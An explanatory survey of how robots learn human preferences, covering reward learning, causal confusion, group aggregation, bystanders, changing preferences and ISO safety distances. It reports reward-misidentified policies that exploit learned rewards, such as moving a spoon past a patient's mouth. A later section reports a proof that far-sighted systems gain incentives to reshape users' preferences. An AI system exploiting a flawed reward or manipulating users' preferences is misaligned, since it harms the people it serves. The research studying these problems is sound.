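People often correct each other physically, and a robot can learn more from a push than from a comparison, because the push shows that something is wrong, when it went wrong and roughly what to do instead. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues studied how robots could learn their objectives from such contact in a 2017 paper, *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*.

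The robot can treat a push as a choice among all the pushes the person could have made. In Bobu and colleagues' version, the probability of a push is proportional to e^(−βC), where C is the cost of the resulting movement under a hypothesis about what the person wants, and β measures how closely the person's actions follow that hypothesis. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with cost as negative reward. If Ben presses the arm down while it carries a glass, hypotheses that favour low paths become more probable.

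If the robot has no feature for height, it may misread the push. Suppose Ben's push also happened to bring the glass nearer to him. A robot that tracks the glass's distance from Ben but not its height above the table could conclude that he wants glasses close to him.

Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it along with the person's preferences. If β is 0, the person's actions look random under all of the robot's hypotheses. A low estimate suggests that the robot's model is missing something, so the robot should infer little from the push.

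The same idea applies to Ana's choices. Suppose β is equally likely at first to be 1, as in the earlier calculation, or 0, meaning that her choices have nothing to do with speed or care. After she chooses A twice, the probability that β is 1 rises slightly, to 0.56, because a liking for speed explains both choices. Then the toddler moves to the other side of the room, and Ana chooses the slow attempt twice because it now stays farther from the toddler. Neither a liking for speed nor a liking for care explains two choices of each kind, so the probability that β is 1 falls to 0.34. The robot now has some reason to doubt its model, but only because the toddler moved.

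Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may want something the robot can't represent, while the robot still finds a plausible explanation for what they did. This becomes more likely as the robot considers more hypotheses, and it may need a lot of varied feedback before every explanation fails. Even then, the robot can't tell from a low β what is missing. Torne and colleagues describe later work by Bobu and others in which people teach the robot individual features, which it then combines into a reward.

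The researchers tested their method on a physical robot arm with seven joints, using people's demonstrations and, in a user study, their pushes. The tasks involved only planning the arm's movements with a small number of features, which is much simpler than laying a table with a family in the room.

Other systems learn from emergency stops and from people taking over. Bıyık notes that many of them apply the same penalty every time someone intervenes, which discards information about what the person did. His group also models when people intervene and when they don't. If Ben lets the robot carry six glasses and stops it only at the seventh, the robot can also learn from the first six. But he may have been looking at his phone, in which case letting it continue is very weak evidence that he approved.

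### When the reward model picks the wrong feature

A reward model can also go wrong when it has all the information it needs. If two things usually occur together in the recordings, it may reward the one that people don't care about. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested for it in three simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm reached for a target. In the others, a robot fed a person with a spoon or scratched an itch on their arm.

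The researchers wrote a true reward for each task and used it, instead of people's preferences, to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They then trained reward models on these labels. On new pairs of the same kind, the reward models picked the better trajectory 97% of the time for reaching, 98% for feeding and 93% for scratching. But policies trained with these models succeeded in 10%, 60% and 1% of attempts at the three tasks, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained with the true rewards.

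In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. Suppose the robot measures the spoon's position as +10 cm when it is in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 cm behind it. In the recordings, a smaller number almost always meant a better attempt, so the reward model learned that smaller was better, when it should have learned that closer to zero was better. The learned reward was therefore highest with the spoon behind the person's head, and the policy moved the spoon in that direction, sometimes past the mouth. The learned reward gave this policy an average score of 277, compared with 124 for the policy that fed people properly.

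The high accuracy on new pairs was misleading because those pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. They contained few if any spoons behind heads, so the mistake barely affected accuracy. But training a policy means searching for the movements that the reward model scores highest, and that search led to movements the recordings didn't cover. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies. The manufacturer of Ana's robot therefore can't tell whether a reward model is safe to use just by checking that it predicts her choices.

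Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the reward model received the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, although the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the movements. The resulting policy folded the arm and spun it. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost steadily as the researchers left more of them in. Missing information and errors in the preferences also made the problem worse.

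A designer could remove inputs that seem irrelevant, but a particular user might care about one of them. The joint speeds didn't matter for reaching the target, but Ben might care about them when the arm is holding his glasses. Tien and colleagues instead emphasize collecting more varied examples and repeatedly asking for feedback as the robot learns. If someone had seen the spoon go behind the person's head and rejected that motion, the reward model would have had evidence against its mistake. It would be better to discover such a mistake in simulation than with a real patient.

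A correct reward doesn't always solve the problem either. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes an example from the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Tien and colleagues note that this can happen even if the reward is correct throughout training, because the policy itself picks up the wrong pattern. They therefore treat it as a separate problem from learning the wrong reward.

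### Letting people name their reasons

If Ana could say that she chose A because it stayed away from the toddler, the robot would not have to guess her reason. Torne and colleagues describe 2026 work by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues that attaches people's written reasons to their preferences and uses them to improve a single reward. Torne and colleagues' own method, *Freeform Preference Learning*, keeps the reasons separate. An annotator watches two complete recordings and picks the better one on each of several *axes*, such as speed, hygiene or carefulness, which the annotator can name in ordinary language.

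One reward model learns all the axes. It is built on a vision-language model, which receives the camera images and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" It scores each moment of the recording, given what has happened so far, and adds up these scores to rate the whole trajectory. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each axis separately. Because the question names the axis, the model can use what it learns from one annotator's "fast" axis to score another's "efficient" axis.

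The researchers then train a policy on the recordings, including the bad ones. The policy is a version of π0.5, the vision-language-action model that often failed to follow preferences in LIBERO-PeRM. Each recording has an instruction and scores, such as 0.5 for speed and −2.1 for hygiene, measured in standard deviations from the average recording. The policy therefore learns what fast, slow, clean and unhygienic attempts look like. When someone uses the robot, they add the scores they want to the instruction, and the policy generates behaviour intended to match them.

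Torne and colleagues tested this on a physical Franka arm with four tasks: setting a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery; moving toast from a tray to a plate; folding a pair of shorts three times; and putting a cube in a chosen bowl. They compared their method with imitation of the original demonstrations, with imitation that also used the robot's successful attempts, and with a reward model trained on overall preferences. They ran each method about 20 times per task. The table gives the success rates and the number of pairs that annotators compared for the new method.

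| Task | Pairs | Imitation | Imitation with successes | Overall preferences | Freeform preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 325 | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 295 | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube in bowl | 250 | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The paper's headline gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between averages of 75% and 37%. The abstract mentions all six tasks, including two simulated ones, but these averages cover only the four physical tasks. Compared with the best alternative for each task, the average gain is 30 points. For the cube, the best alternative was another version of overall preferences, which reached 43%. The result for shorts is the least certain, because it compares 11 successes with 6, each out of 20 attempts (55% and 30%).

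The researchers also checked whether their method did better only because it collected more answers. Annotators typically gave about five answers for each pair of toast recordings, so the overall-preference method in the table used about five times as many toast pairs, 1,492 in all. It still succeeded only 10% of the time, probably because many of these choices were hard to make. One attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another might use the gripper's fingers, which is less hygienic. To choose an overall winner, an annotator has to decide how much each fault matters, and may decide differently next time.

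Freeform comparisons were about 1.85 times as fast per answer, because an annotator watched each pair of recordings once and answered several questions about it. But at that rate, answering five questions about a pair would take Ana about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference. The robot also needed between 100 and 148 demonstrations for every physical task except the cube, and between 128 and 400 recorded attempts of its own. A household would not want to supply that much data for each chore.

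In the first simulated task, a robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct containers without dropping them. It succeeded 84% of the time with freeform preferences and 79% with overall preferences, a difference well within the margin of error. When the researchers averaged the scores on all the axes and used the average to weight the training examples, success fell to 18%. For this task, giving the policy its target scores seems to have mattered much more than having several axes.

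The other simulated task required the robot to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations included fast and slow attempts on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The new method combined the speed of the fast attempts with the choice of the right peg and succeeded every time, taking about 253 steps, while the alternatives took at least 334. With different target scores, the same policy could put the nut on the left peg. In simulation, though, the reward model took no language input and had a separate output for each axis, so these results don't test whether the robot understands an axis described in words.

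Annotators could name their own axes in only some of the physical tests. For the toast, they produced 41 different labels, which the researchers reduced to five axes for the policy. The researchers chose the axes for the table and the cube in advance. For the shorts, one part of the paper describes the axes as predefined, while another says that annotators wrote them. The paper also reports that, as the robot improved, these axes shifted from whether it made each fold to wrinkles and alignment.

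Freeform preferences might have helped with the sleeping toddler. Ana could have named "distance from the child" as an axis, and the reward model could have learned it from the camera images if the toddler was visible. But she would have had to think of it before the policy was trained, because the policy accepts only a fixed set of axes. The reward model could also learn an axis wrongly. If every attempt that kept away from the toddler was also quiet, the model might reward quietness instead. Torne and colleagues did not test for this kind of mistake.

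The method also doesn't determine how much Ana values speed relative to care. Someone has to enter the target scores, and the researchers say that choosing good ones automatically is still a problem. If the targets for speed and care are both very high, they may call for something the robot has never done and perhaps can't do. With answers from several people, someone would also have to decide how to combine them.

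### Learning from twenty rankings

A reward model that works from camera images usually needs many examples because it has to learn what to look at as well as what people like. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* that collecting 200 rankings for one task took them about a day. Their method, RAPL, uses people's feedback only to teach the robot what to look at.

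In RAPL, the person ranks three videos of the robot. RAPL then adjusts the part of a neural network that turns images into numbers, so that videos the person considers similar get similar numbers. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, but with distances between videos in place of rewards. To measure the distance between two videos, it matches the frames of one with the frames of the other so that the total difference is as small as possible, a technique called *optimal transport*. It then rewards new attempts for resembling, by the same measure, a video the person liked.

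In simulation, a program gave the preferences. After 150 rankings, a Franka arm trained with RAPL pushed objects together to a goal in about 70% of attempts, compared with about 10% for the other learned rewards. With 25 rankings, RAPL still reached about 45%. Tian and colleagues also examined which parts of the image each system relied on. A standard reward model trained on the same 150 rankings relied on the robot's arm and the background, which can lead to causal confusion, while RAPL relied on the objects and the goal. RAPL also worked when the researchers trained the reward on videos of one kind of arm and used it for another, though they tested this only in simulation.

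The researchers then used a physical Franka arm. The user wanted it to pick up a cup by its handle, hold a bag of crisps by the edges, and lift a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. The original policy often did these tasks in ways the user disliked. For each task, RAPL learned from 20 human rankings, then imitated the annotator to produce 200 more. The robot learned from these with *direct preference optimization*, which makes preferred actions more probable without a separate search for high rewards. The user then judged its behaviour in 15 arrangements of the objects.

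| Task | Original policy | Standard reward model, 20 rankings | Standard reward model, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | Human labels, 100 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 20% | 30% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Fork | 20% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Bag | 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 60% |

On average, RAPL did as well with 20 human rankings as direct training did with 100, which is the basis for the claim that it needs a fifth as much feedback. With 15 trials per task, each trial changes the score by about 7 percentage points, so RAPL's small advantages on the cup and bag tasks may be chance. The improvement over the original policy is much larger, but the fork policy still failed half the time. The method also started from 100 demonstrations that already included different ways of doing the task, so it only had to choose among behaviours the robot had learned.

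### Choosing what to show

The robot can also save Ana's time by choosing better questions. Her choice between the fast attempt and the careful one could give the robot at most one *bit* of information, enough to settle which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. But because people make mistakes, her first answer gave only about 0.22 bits on average. After she chose A twice, asking about the same pair again would give about 0.07 bits. If the attempts differed twice as much in speed and care, her first answer would give about 0.59 bits, because she would be less likely to choose the wrong one.

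A robot can calculate these values and ask the question with the highest *information gain*. Bıyık reports that his group's version needed about a tenth as much data as earlier methods. It also lets people answer "about the same" and can determine when to stop asking. His group has used comparisons and ratings on a physical exoskeleton to learn how its wearers want to walk.

If a robot always asks the most informative question, Ana could answer many questions without seeing it get any better. The robot learns most from options that its current estimate of her preferences rates equally, and as the estimate improves, she may also find them about equally good, and often mediocre. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines information gain with CMA-ES, a search method that tries variations around the best behaviour so far and moves towards those that people rank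 highly. CMA-ES alone shows visible improvement, but its options can be so similar that people struggle to rank them. The combined method, CMA-ES-IG, generates many variations, divides them into groups and shows one from the middle of each.

The researchers first tested CMA-ES-IG with simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Choosing questions purely for information gain gave better estimates when the preferences had 4 or 8 features, but CMA-ES-IG did better with 16 or 32. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.37 for information gain. It also took about 5 milliseconds to choose a question, compared with more than 6 seconds for information gain.

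Fourteen people then used the methods to teach two physical robots. They taught a JACO arm how to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom how to express happiness, sadness and anger. In each round, they watched three movements and ranked them. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated CMA-ES-IG's responsiveness to their feedback at 5.2 on average, compared with 4.7 for CMA-ES and 4.5 for information gain. They also found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than CMA-ES and ranked it first overall.

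These tasks had only 4 and 6 features, and in simulations with that few, information gain had estimated preferences at least as well. People therefore preferred a method that may have learned slightly less about them, apparently because they could see the robot improving. That could be worthwhile if it keeps Ana answering questions. But nobody knows the participants' true preferences, so the study can't show which method learned them best. The participants were university students aged 19 to 32, and they chose from movements based on prepared sets of 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures. Someone who controls a computer with their eyes or breath might find even three movements hard to rank, and Dennler and colleagues recommend testing with such users next.

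## People who disagree, and people who change their minds

A robot that learns from a whole household will get conflicting answers. The simplest approach is to pool them and train one reward model on them all. Suppose Ana picks the fast attempt at laying the table with probability 0.77, as in the earlier calculation, and Ben, whose priorities are the reverse, picks it with probability 0.23. If they answer equally often, the fast attempt is chosen half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that means the two attempts have equal rewards, so the robot treats them as equally good, although Ana and Ben both care which one it chooses.

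More answers only make the robot more certain of this. It also has no reason to look for a compromise, because an attempt halfway between the two gets the same reward as either. If Ana answers three times as often as Ben, the fast attempt wins about 64% of the time, so Ana's greater patience for questions makes the household appear to prefer speed.

Recording who gave each answer would show the robot that it is dealing with two opinions, but it would still need a rule for combining them.

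### Adding, protecting the worst-off, or multiplying

Suppose the robot can follow a fast policy, a careful one or one in between, and that satisfaction runs from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Careful | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A robot that maximizes the sum should choose either extreme, while one that maximizes the minimum or the product should choose the middle policy. People's preferences are the same in each case, so the designer's choice of rule determines how the robot lays the table.

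The sum counts a gain equally whoever receives it, which is sensible if speed matters a lot to Ana and Ben would hardly notice. But it doesn't account for how satisfaction is divided, so the robot could please Ana at every dinner. It also requires both people's scores to be on the same scale. If Ben's scores were twice as large, the careful policy would have the highest sum, at 2.1, against 1.5 for the middle policy and 1.2 for the fast one. A robot that learns from choices can't easily check whether the scales match, because Bradley-Terry scores grow when someone answers more consistently, even if they don't care more.

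Maximizing the minimum score protects whoever would do worst, however much everyone else loses. A robot following this rule would choose 0.5 for each person over 0.49 for Ana and 1.0 for Ben, which halves Ben's satisfaction to raise Ana's by 0.01. The rule also gives Ben a reason to report low scores. In a large group, the lowest score may be the one the robot has estimated least accurately.

The product penalizes inequality without ignoring the better-off person. Doubling Ben's scores doubles all three products and doesn't change their order, so the product avoids the problem of scale. But the order does depend on where zero is set. Adding 2 to every score gives the extremes a product of 6.3 and the middle 6.25, so the extremes rank higher. A natural choice of zero is what each person would have without the robot, but someone has to estimate that. One person can also veto a policy by scoring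 it zero.

Taking turns may be better than any of the three policies. If the robot alternates between fast and careful dinners, Ana and Ben each average 0.55, which is more than the middle policy gives them. The minimum and the product both favour alternating when applied to these averages. Alternating works for speed, since Ana may not mind a slow dinner when no guests are coming, but not for the glasses, because a glass that breaks on Ana's night is still broken on Ben's.

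### A few policies for many people

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, argue against training a separate policy for each customer, even when customers don't share a robot. Each customer gives only a few answers, some of them mistaken, so a reward model trained on one person's answers is unreliable. Someone also has to check every policy before release. In the United States, a powered leg exoskeleton for medical use needs software validation, a risk analysis and a clinical evaluation. A company could do this for three policies, but it could hardly do it for a separate policy for every wearer.

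The PREC method sorts users into groups and trains one policy per group. The company chooses the number of groups. Each user labels short clips of the robot as good or bad, instead of comparing pairs.

PREC first trains an *encoder* on the recordings from all users, without their labels. The encoder is a network that turns the robot's state and action into 128 numbers, and it is trained to predict how the state will change at the next step. It therefore learns how the robot moves without learning anyone's labelling mistakes. After this training, PREC keeps the encoder fixed.

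Each group gets a small reward model that works from the encoder's numbers. A clip's score is its average reward, and the logistic function turns the score into the probability that the group would call the clip good. To place a user in a group, PREC takes each group's model in turn and multiplies the probabilities it gives to that user's labels. Suppose Ana has labelled three clips, and the first group's model gives her labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, while the second's gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.50 and 0.06. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, Ana belongs to the first with a probability of 0.89, and PREC puts her there.

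PREC then retrains each group's reward model on its members' labels, plus everyone else's labels at a weight of 0.05, so that the model for a group of two or three people doesn't fit their mistakes. It reassigns the users to groups and repeats the process for eight rounds. Kim and colleagues prove that no round lowers the quantity PREC maximizes, though this doesn't guarantee that it finds the right groups. Finally, each group's reward model rescores all the old recordings, and a policy learns from them without any new attempts.

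The researchers tested PREC on four simulated bodies that walk, run or hop. The 30 users were programs that each weighted three features, such as energy efficiency, posture and regularity of gait, and labeled a clip good if the weighted score was above 0.5. With 50 labels per user and five groups, PREC scored 0.54 on a measure of how well separated the groups are, where 1 is best. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it was given the three features and PREC wasn't. With only two groups, the scores were almost the same (0.64 and 0.62).

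Kim and colleagues measured satisfaction by the average over all users, the average of the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which ranks policies in the same order as the product. With 50 or 100 labels per user, PREC with three or five groups beat a single shared policy and individual policies on all three measures. This largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. But some users still did badly. Averaged over two, three and five groups, the worst-off 30% scored 0.585 with the one-legged Hopper and only 0.165 with the four-legged Ant.

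With 500 labels per user in the Hopper test, individual policies had the highest average and geometric mean. The only argument left there for grouping users is that three policies should need less testing than thirty, and nobody measured how much testing was needed. A policy that suits one exoskeleton wearer might trip another with a different build, so each policy would still need tests on many bodies. The number of policies can also understate the testing needed. Torne and colleagues' table-setting robot has one policy, but it behaves differently depending on the target scores for speed and care, so a tester would have to cover those settings too.

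PREC has been tested only with simulated movement and programmed users. Kim and colleagues plan to try it next with people and physical robots. Even if it works there, it won't settle a dispute within one household. PREC might put Ana in a fast group and Ben in a careful one, but that wouldn't decide how the robot they share should lay the table.

### People who give no feedback

The toddler labels nothing, so PREC would not put her in any group. Counting her can change the outcome. Suppose the fast policy is worth 0.2 to her, the careful one 0.8 and the middle one 0.6. The sums become 1.3, 1.9 and 1.6, which breaks the tie in favour of the careful policy, though the middle one still has the highest minimum and the highest product. But someone has to decide that she counts and then make up her numbers.

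Researchers who study robots in public places call bystanders *incidentally copresent persons*. According to *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), the usual models of technology acceptance assume that someone intends to use the machine. The paper therefore uses a separate concept, *existence acceptance*, for a bystander's passive approval of a robot's presence. This approval is weak evidence of what bystanders want, since a person who says nothing may be content or may have no way to object.

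A user's interests and a bystander's can also conflict. *NarraGuide* (2025) describes a museum robot that let people explore the exhibits remotely. It carried a sign saying it was recording for a study, and most visitors who noticed it walked away. Some remote users enjoyed watching the visitors, and one was more interested in them than in the geology exhibits. Another found them annoying when they blocked the camera. A robot that learned only from its users might learn to film people or to avoid them, depending on who used it.

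Researchers don't always consult bystanders either. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a study of robotic trash barrels, asked people for consent after they had interacted with the robots but didn't ask passers-by. It acknowledges that hiding the robots' operators could count as deception, but considers these encounters trivial. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), another street study, also didn't seek consent from people it recorded in passing. This may be reasonable on a street that people cross in a minute, but less so for a dinner guest who spends the whole evening in front of a robot's cameras.

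One proposal is to have a model imagine what bystanders would say. To build their household scenes, Han and colleagues had language models list the people the robot's decision would affect, then write each person's reaction to every possible action and whether they would support or oppose it. A robot could do something similar before acting. Two of the researchers audited the automatic quality checks, which gives some evidence that the reactions suit the scenes. But the people in the scenes are fictional, so the audit doesn't show that real guests or parents would react the same way. And a planner that undervalues privacy, as the ones they tested did, might neglect something that matters more to a guest than to Ana, who chose to buy the robot.

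For children and people under care, human rights law offers a starting point. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a child's best interests are a primary consideration, and adults should give weight to the child's own views according to age and maturity. Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, states should support disabled people in exercising their legal capacity. Neither convention provides a quantity that a robot could maximize. At Ana's dinner, the toddler's parent is the obvious person to speak for her, but the parent is a guest and can't instruct the robot either.

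People under care can often speak for themselves, but the robot may take its instructions from someone else. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that runs frailty tests on older adults. A caregiver might want to repeat a test when the older person refuses because they don't feel safe. The robot weighs reasons instead of satisfaction scores. Each reason counts for or against an option, such as repeating the test, and has a strength between 0 and 1. The robot's own observations are also treated as reasons.

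If an option starts with strength τ, and E is the total strength of its supporting reasons minus that of its attacking ones, its final strength is:

τ + (1 − τ) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

τ − τ × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

Suppose both options start at 0.5, the caregiver's reason has a strength of 0.7 and the older person's has a strength of 0.6. E is 0.1 for repeating the test, which gives a final strength of 0.505, and −0.1 for stopping, which gives 0.495, so the robot repeats the test. If it then detects a risk of falling, with a strength of 0.8, E for repeating drops to −0.7. The final strengths become 0.34 for repeating and 0.66 for stopping, so the robot stops.

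This method lets the family see which reason decided the matter and challenge it. The robot can also take in a new reason without retraining, and in a tie it can ask people for more information. Civit and colleagues criticize other methods for relying on hand-set utility functions, but someone has to set the strengths here as well. In this example, the caregiver wins at first only because 0.7 is greater than 0.6. A refusal also probably shouldn't be treated as one reason among others. If an older person says no to a physical test, most clinicians would stop, however many good reasons there were to continue. Civit and colleagues demonstrate the method on an illustrative case, so we don't yet know whether caregivers and patients would accept its decisions.

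### People who change their minds

The discussion so far has treated each person's preferences as fixed. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people use a robot repeatedly. Five blind people and one with low vision, aged 18 to 69, walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot for about an hour, once a week for three weeks.

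When something blocked the way, participants could press a button to have the robot say "Excuse me, please move" or ask for help. They could also speak for themselves or try to move the obstacle. The museum was open to the public, but the researchers used actors to stage some of the obstructions so that all participants would face similar problems. They didn't tell participants about the actors.

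The table shows how often each participant had the robot speak, out of the times they did something about an obstruction. Hata and colleagues report percentages. They describe these as shares of all obstacle alerts, but the figures only fit their other results as shares of the alerts that participants acted on, which gives these counts:

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
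| P1 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| P2 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 25 of 27 |
| P3 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| P4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
| P5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| P6 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 11 |

The average share rose from 48% in the first week to 77% in the second and stayed there, but hardly any participants followed that pattern. P4 relied on the robot from the start because she found it hard to call out to strangers. P5 spoke for himself at first, then left the task entirely to the robot as he came to trust it. P1 said in the first week that he had always wanted to do the same things as sighted people, so he saw no need for the robot's voice. A week later the museum was noisy and people often couldn't hear him, so he used the robot's voice more than half the time. Then he mostly went back to speaking for himself.

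A robot that settled on P1's preference after one session would have been wrong the following week. But his underlying preference may never have changed. Perhaps he always wanted to speak for himself when people could hear him. In that case, the robot should learn a rule that depends on noise, because giving more weight to recent behaviour would fit it to last week's noise level instead of the current one. In his answers to the researchers, he agreed more strongly over the three weeks that the robot should be the one to ask, yet in the last week he let it do so only once.

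Some participants also learned when to leave the robot alone. P6 acted on 71% of obstacle alerts in the first week and 39% in the third. P2 came to recognize that the robot's small back-and-forth movements meant it was searching for a way round. A robot that learns from interventions could therefore misread new users, who may step in because they don't yet know what it is doing rather than because they are dissatisfied. However, P1 stepped in more often by the third week.

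These numbers are small, and P1's reversal depends on about 15 decisions. The obstacles and crowds in the museum changed from week to week, which may explain some of the differences. In the later weeks, the researchers also reminded participants of their previous ratings before asking for new ones, which could have affected the answers. Still, for three of the six participants, the first session did not predict their later behavior well, and many studies of preference learning have only one session.

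### When the robot changes what people want

Using the robot may have led P5 to stop asking strangers for help himself. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that we should expect such effects, because a robot that adapts to people also changes their behaviour and, through it, their preferences. According to the paper, people may also prefer different things in different company, so it isn't obvious which preference is the true one.

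Experiments show that robots can influence people's behavior, at least for a while. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), people drove repeatedly alongside an autonomous car programmed to make them yield. They yielded at first, but less often as they got used to the car. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) found the same pattern in further user studies. It attributes the decline to the robots' fixed models of people, which assume that the same action will always get the same response. The 2022 paper proposes making the robot less predictable to maintain its influence. This might help a car merge, but someone carrying hot soup past a household robot needs to know where it will go next. Both papers study people's behavior, which doesn't show that their preferences changed.

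A robot could have an incentive to change people's preferences even if nobody intended it to. Suppose Ben likes the good glasses, but the robot carries them so slowly that he rates each dinner 6 out of 10. He would rate dinners with plastic cups 1 at first, but after three of them he would get used to the cups and rate each later dinner 9. A robot that maximizes his total rating over five dinners uses the glasses, which total 30 points, compared with 21 for the cups. Over ten dinners, the glasses total 60 and the cups 66, so the robot uses the cups, and Ben gets used to them.

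*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves a general version of this. A system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change someone's preferences permanently if it can and if the person's average score would be higher afterwards. Planning less far ahead would protect Ben's glasses, but the system would also miss the long-term harm of other kinds of influence, such as clickbait that people enjoy at first and later resent.

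The paper's eight definitions of alignment amount to different rules for scoring the system:

| Scoring rule | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Scores each moment by what the person wants then | Can reward gradual influence |
| Final | Scores everything by what the person wants at the end | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial | Scores everything by what the person wanted at the start | Ignores later changes of mind |
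| Natural shifts | Uses the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them and can still allow harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | Forbids any change to how preferences would have developed | May rule out almost any action |
| Myopic | Considers only the next step | Makes the system less capable and still allows some influence |
| Privileged | Uses one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
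| Unanimous | Acts only if every version of the person finds this at least as good as inaction | May rule out any action |

Under the final rule, the robot has an even stronger reason to use plastic cups, because once Ben is used to them, he gives all ten dinners 9 points. The initial rule keeps the glasses, but it would also keep them if Ben later came to prefer plastic for his own reasons. The initial rule can even push people away from what they originally wanted. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would keep encouraging him to write while he was miserable.

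The paper's proposed unanimous rule handles the glasses well in some cases. Suppose that without the robot, Ben would put out the glasses himself, and that both today's Ben and the Ben who is used to plastic would rate those dinners 5 because of the work. Plastic cups fail the test because today's Ben rates them 1. The robot may put out the glasses if the Ben who is used to plastic would rate dinners with the robot's help at least 5. If he would rate them only 4, the robot may not put out either and has to stand idle.

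The paper assumes that the system already knows every version of the person and what would cause each change. A household robot would have to estimate both. It would also have to define inaction, which is harder in a kitchen than in theory. If the robot stands still, Ben might put out his own glasses, or he might wait for it to move.

Even perfect estimates wouldn't show which influence is acceptable. The paper points out that changing the story in an example can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same. If the plastic cups were exercises that a patient hated for three weeks and then valued, the same scores would describe the work of a good physiotherapist. The robot can't distinguish these cases by their scores, so its designers or users have to say beforehand which changes it may try to bring about.

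## Keeping people safe while the robot moves and acts

A robot that knew exactly what Ana and Ben wanted could still hit the toddler if its arm took too long to brake. Factory engineers have two established ways to prevent such injuries. They can keep the robot far enough from people that it always has time to stop, or they can allow contact and limit how hard the robot hits.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) described both methods in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how ISO moved this material into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. The distance formula is now binding. The force limits, which cover 29 regions of the body, are officially only guidance, but the main text refers to them. A company that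 installs a robot designed for contact must measure the forces and pressures the robot produces. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole job, including the tool the robot holds.

Neither document covers Ana's kitchen. ISO (2025) excludes household products, healthcare and any place open to the public or to adults who aren't at work. It also excludes the hazards of moving around on a mobile base, which most household helpers would need to do. According to *Robots and robotic devices collaborative robots*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, doesn't apply to non-industrial robots, though its principles can be useful for them. ISO published a separate standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, in 2014. But when researchers need a speed limit for a robot near a person, they mostly turn to ISO/TS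 15066.

### Keeping a distance

The first method requires the robot to start braking while it still has room to stop before the person reaches it. The required distance is a sum:

distance = person's movement + robot's movement before braking + braking distance + intrusion distance + position errors

The person's movement is the distance they travel while the robot reacts and brakes. The intrusion distance is how far a hand can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. If the system can't measure how fast someone is moving, it assumes 1.6 metres per second when they are more than half a metre away and 2.0 metres per second when they are closer.

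Suppose Ben walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while it moves towards him at 0.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. Ben covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres before it starts braking and 0.5 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.075 metres while it brakes. With another 0.1 metres for sensing error, and nothing for intrusion, the distance is about 0.87 metres.

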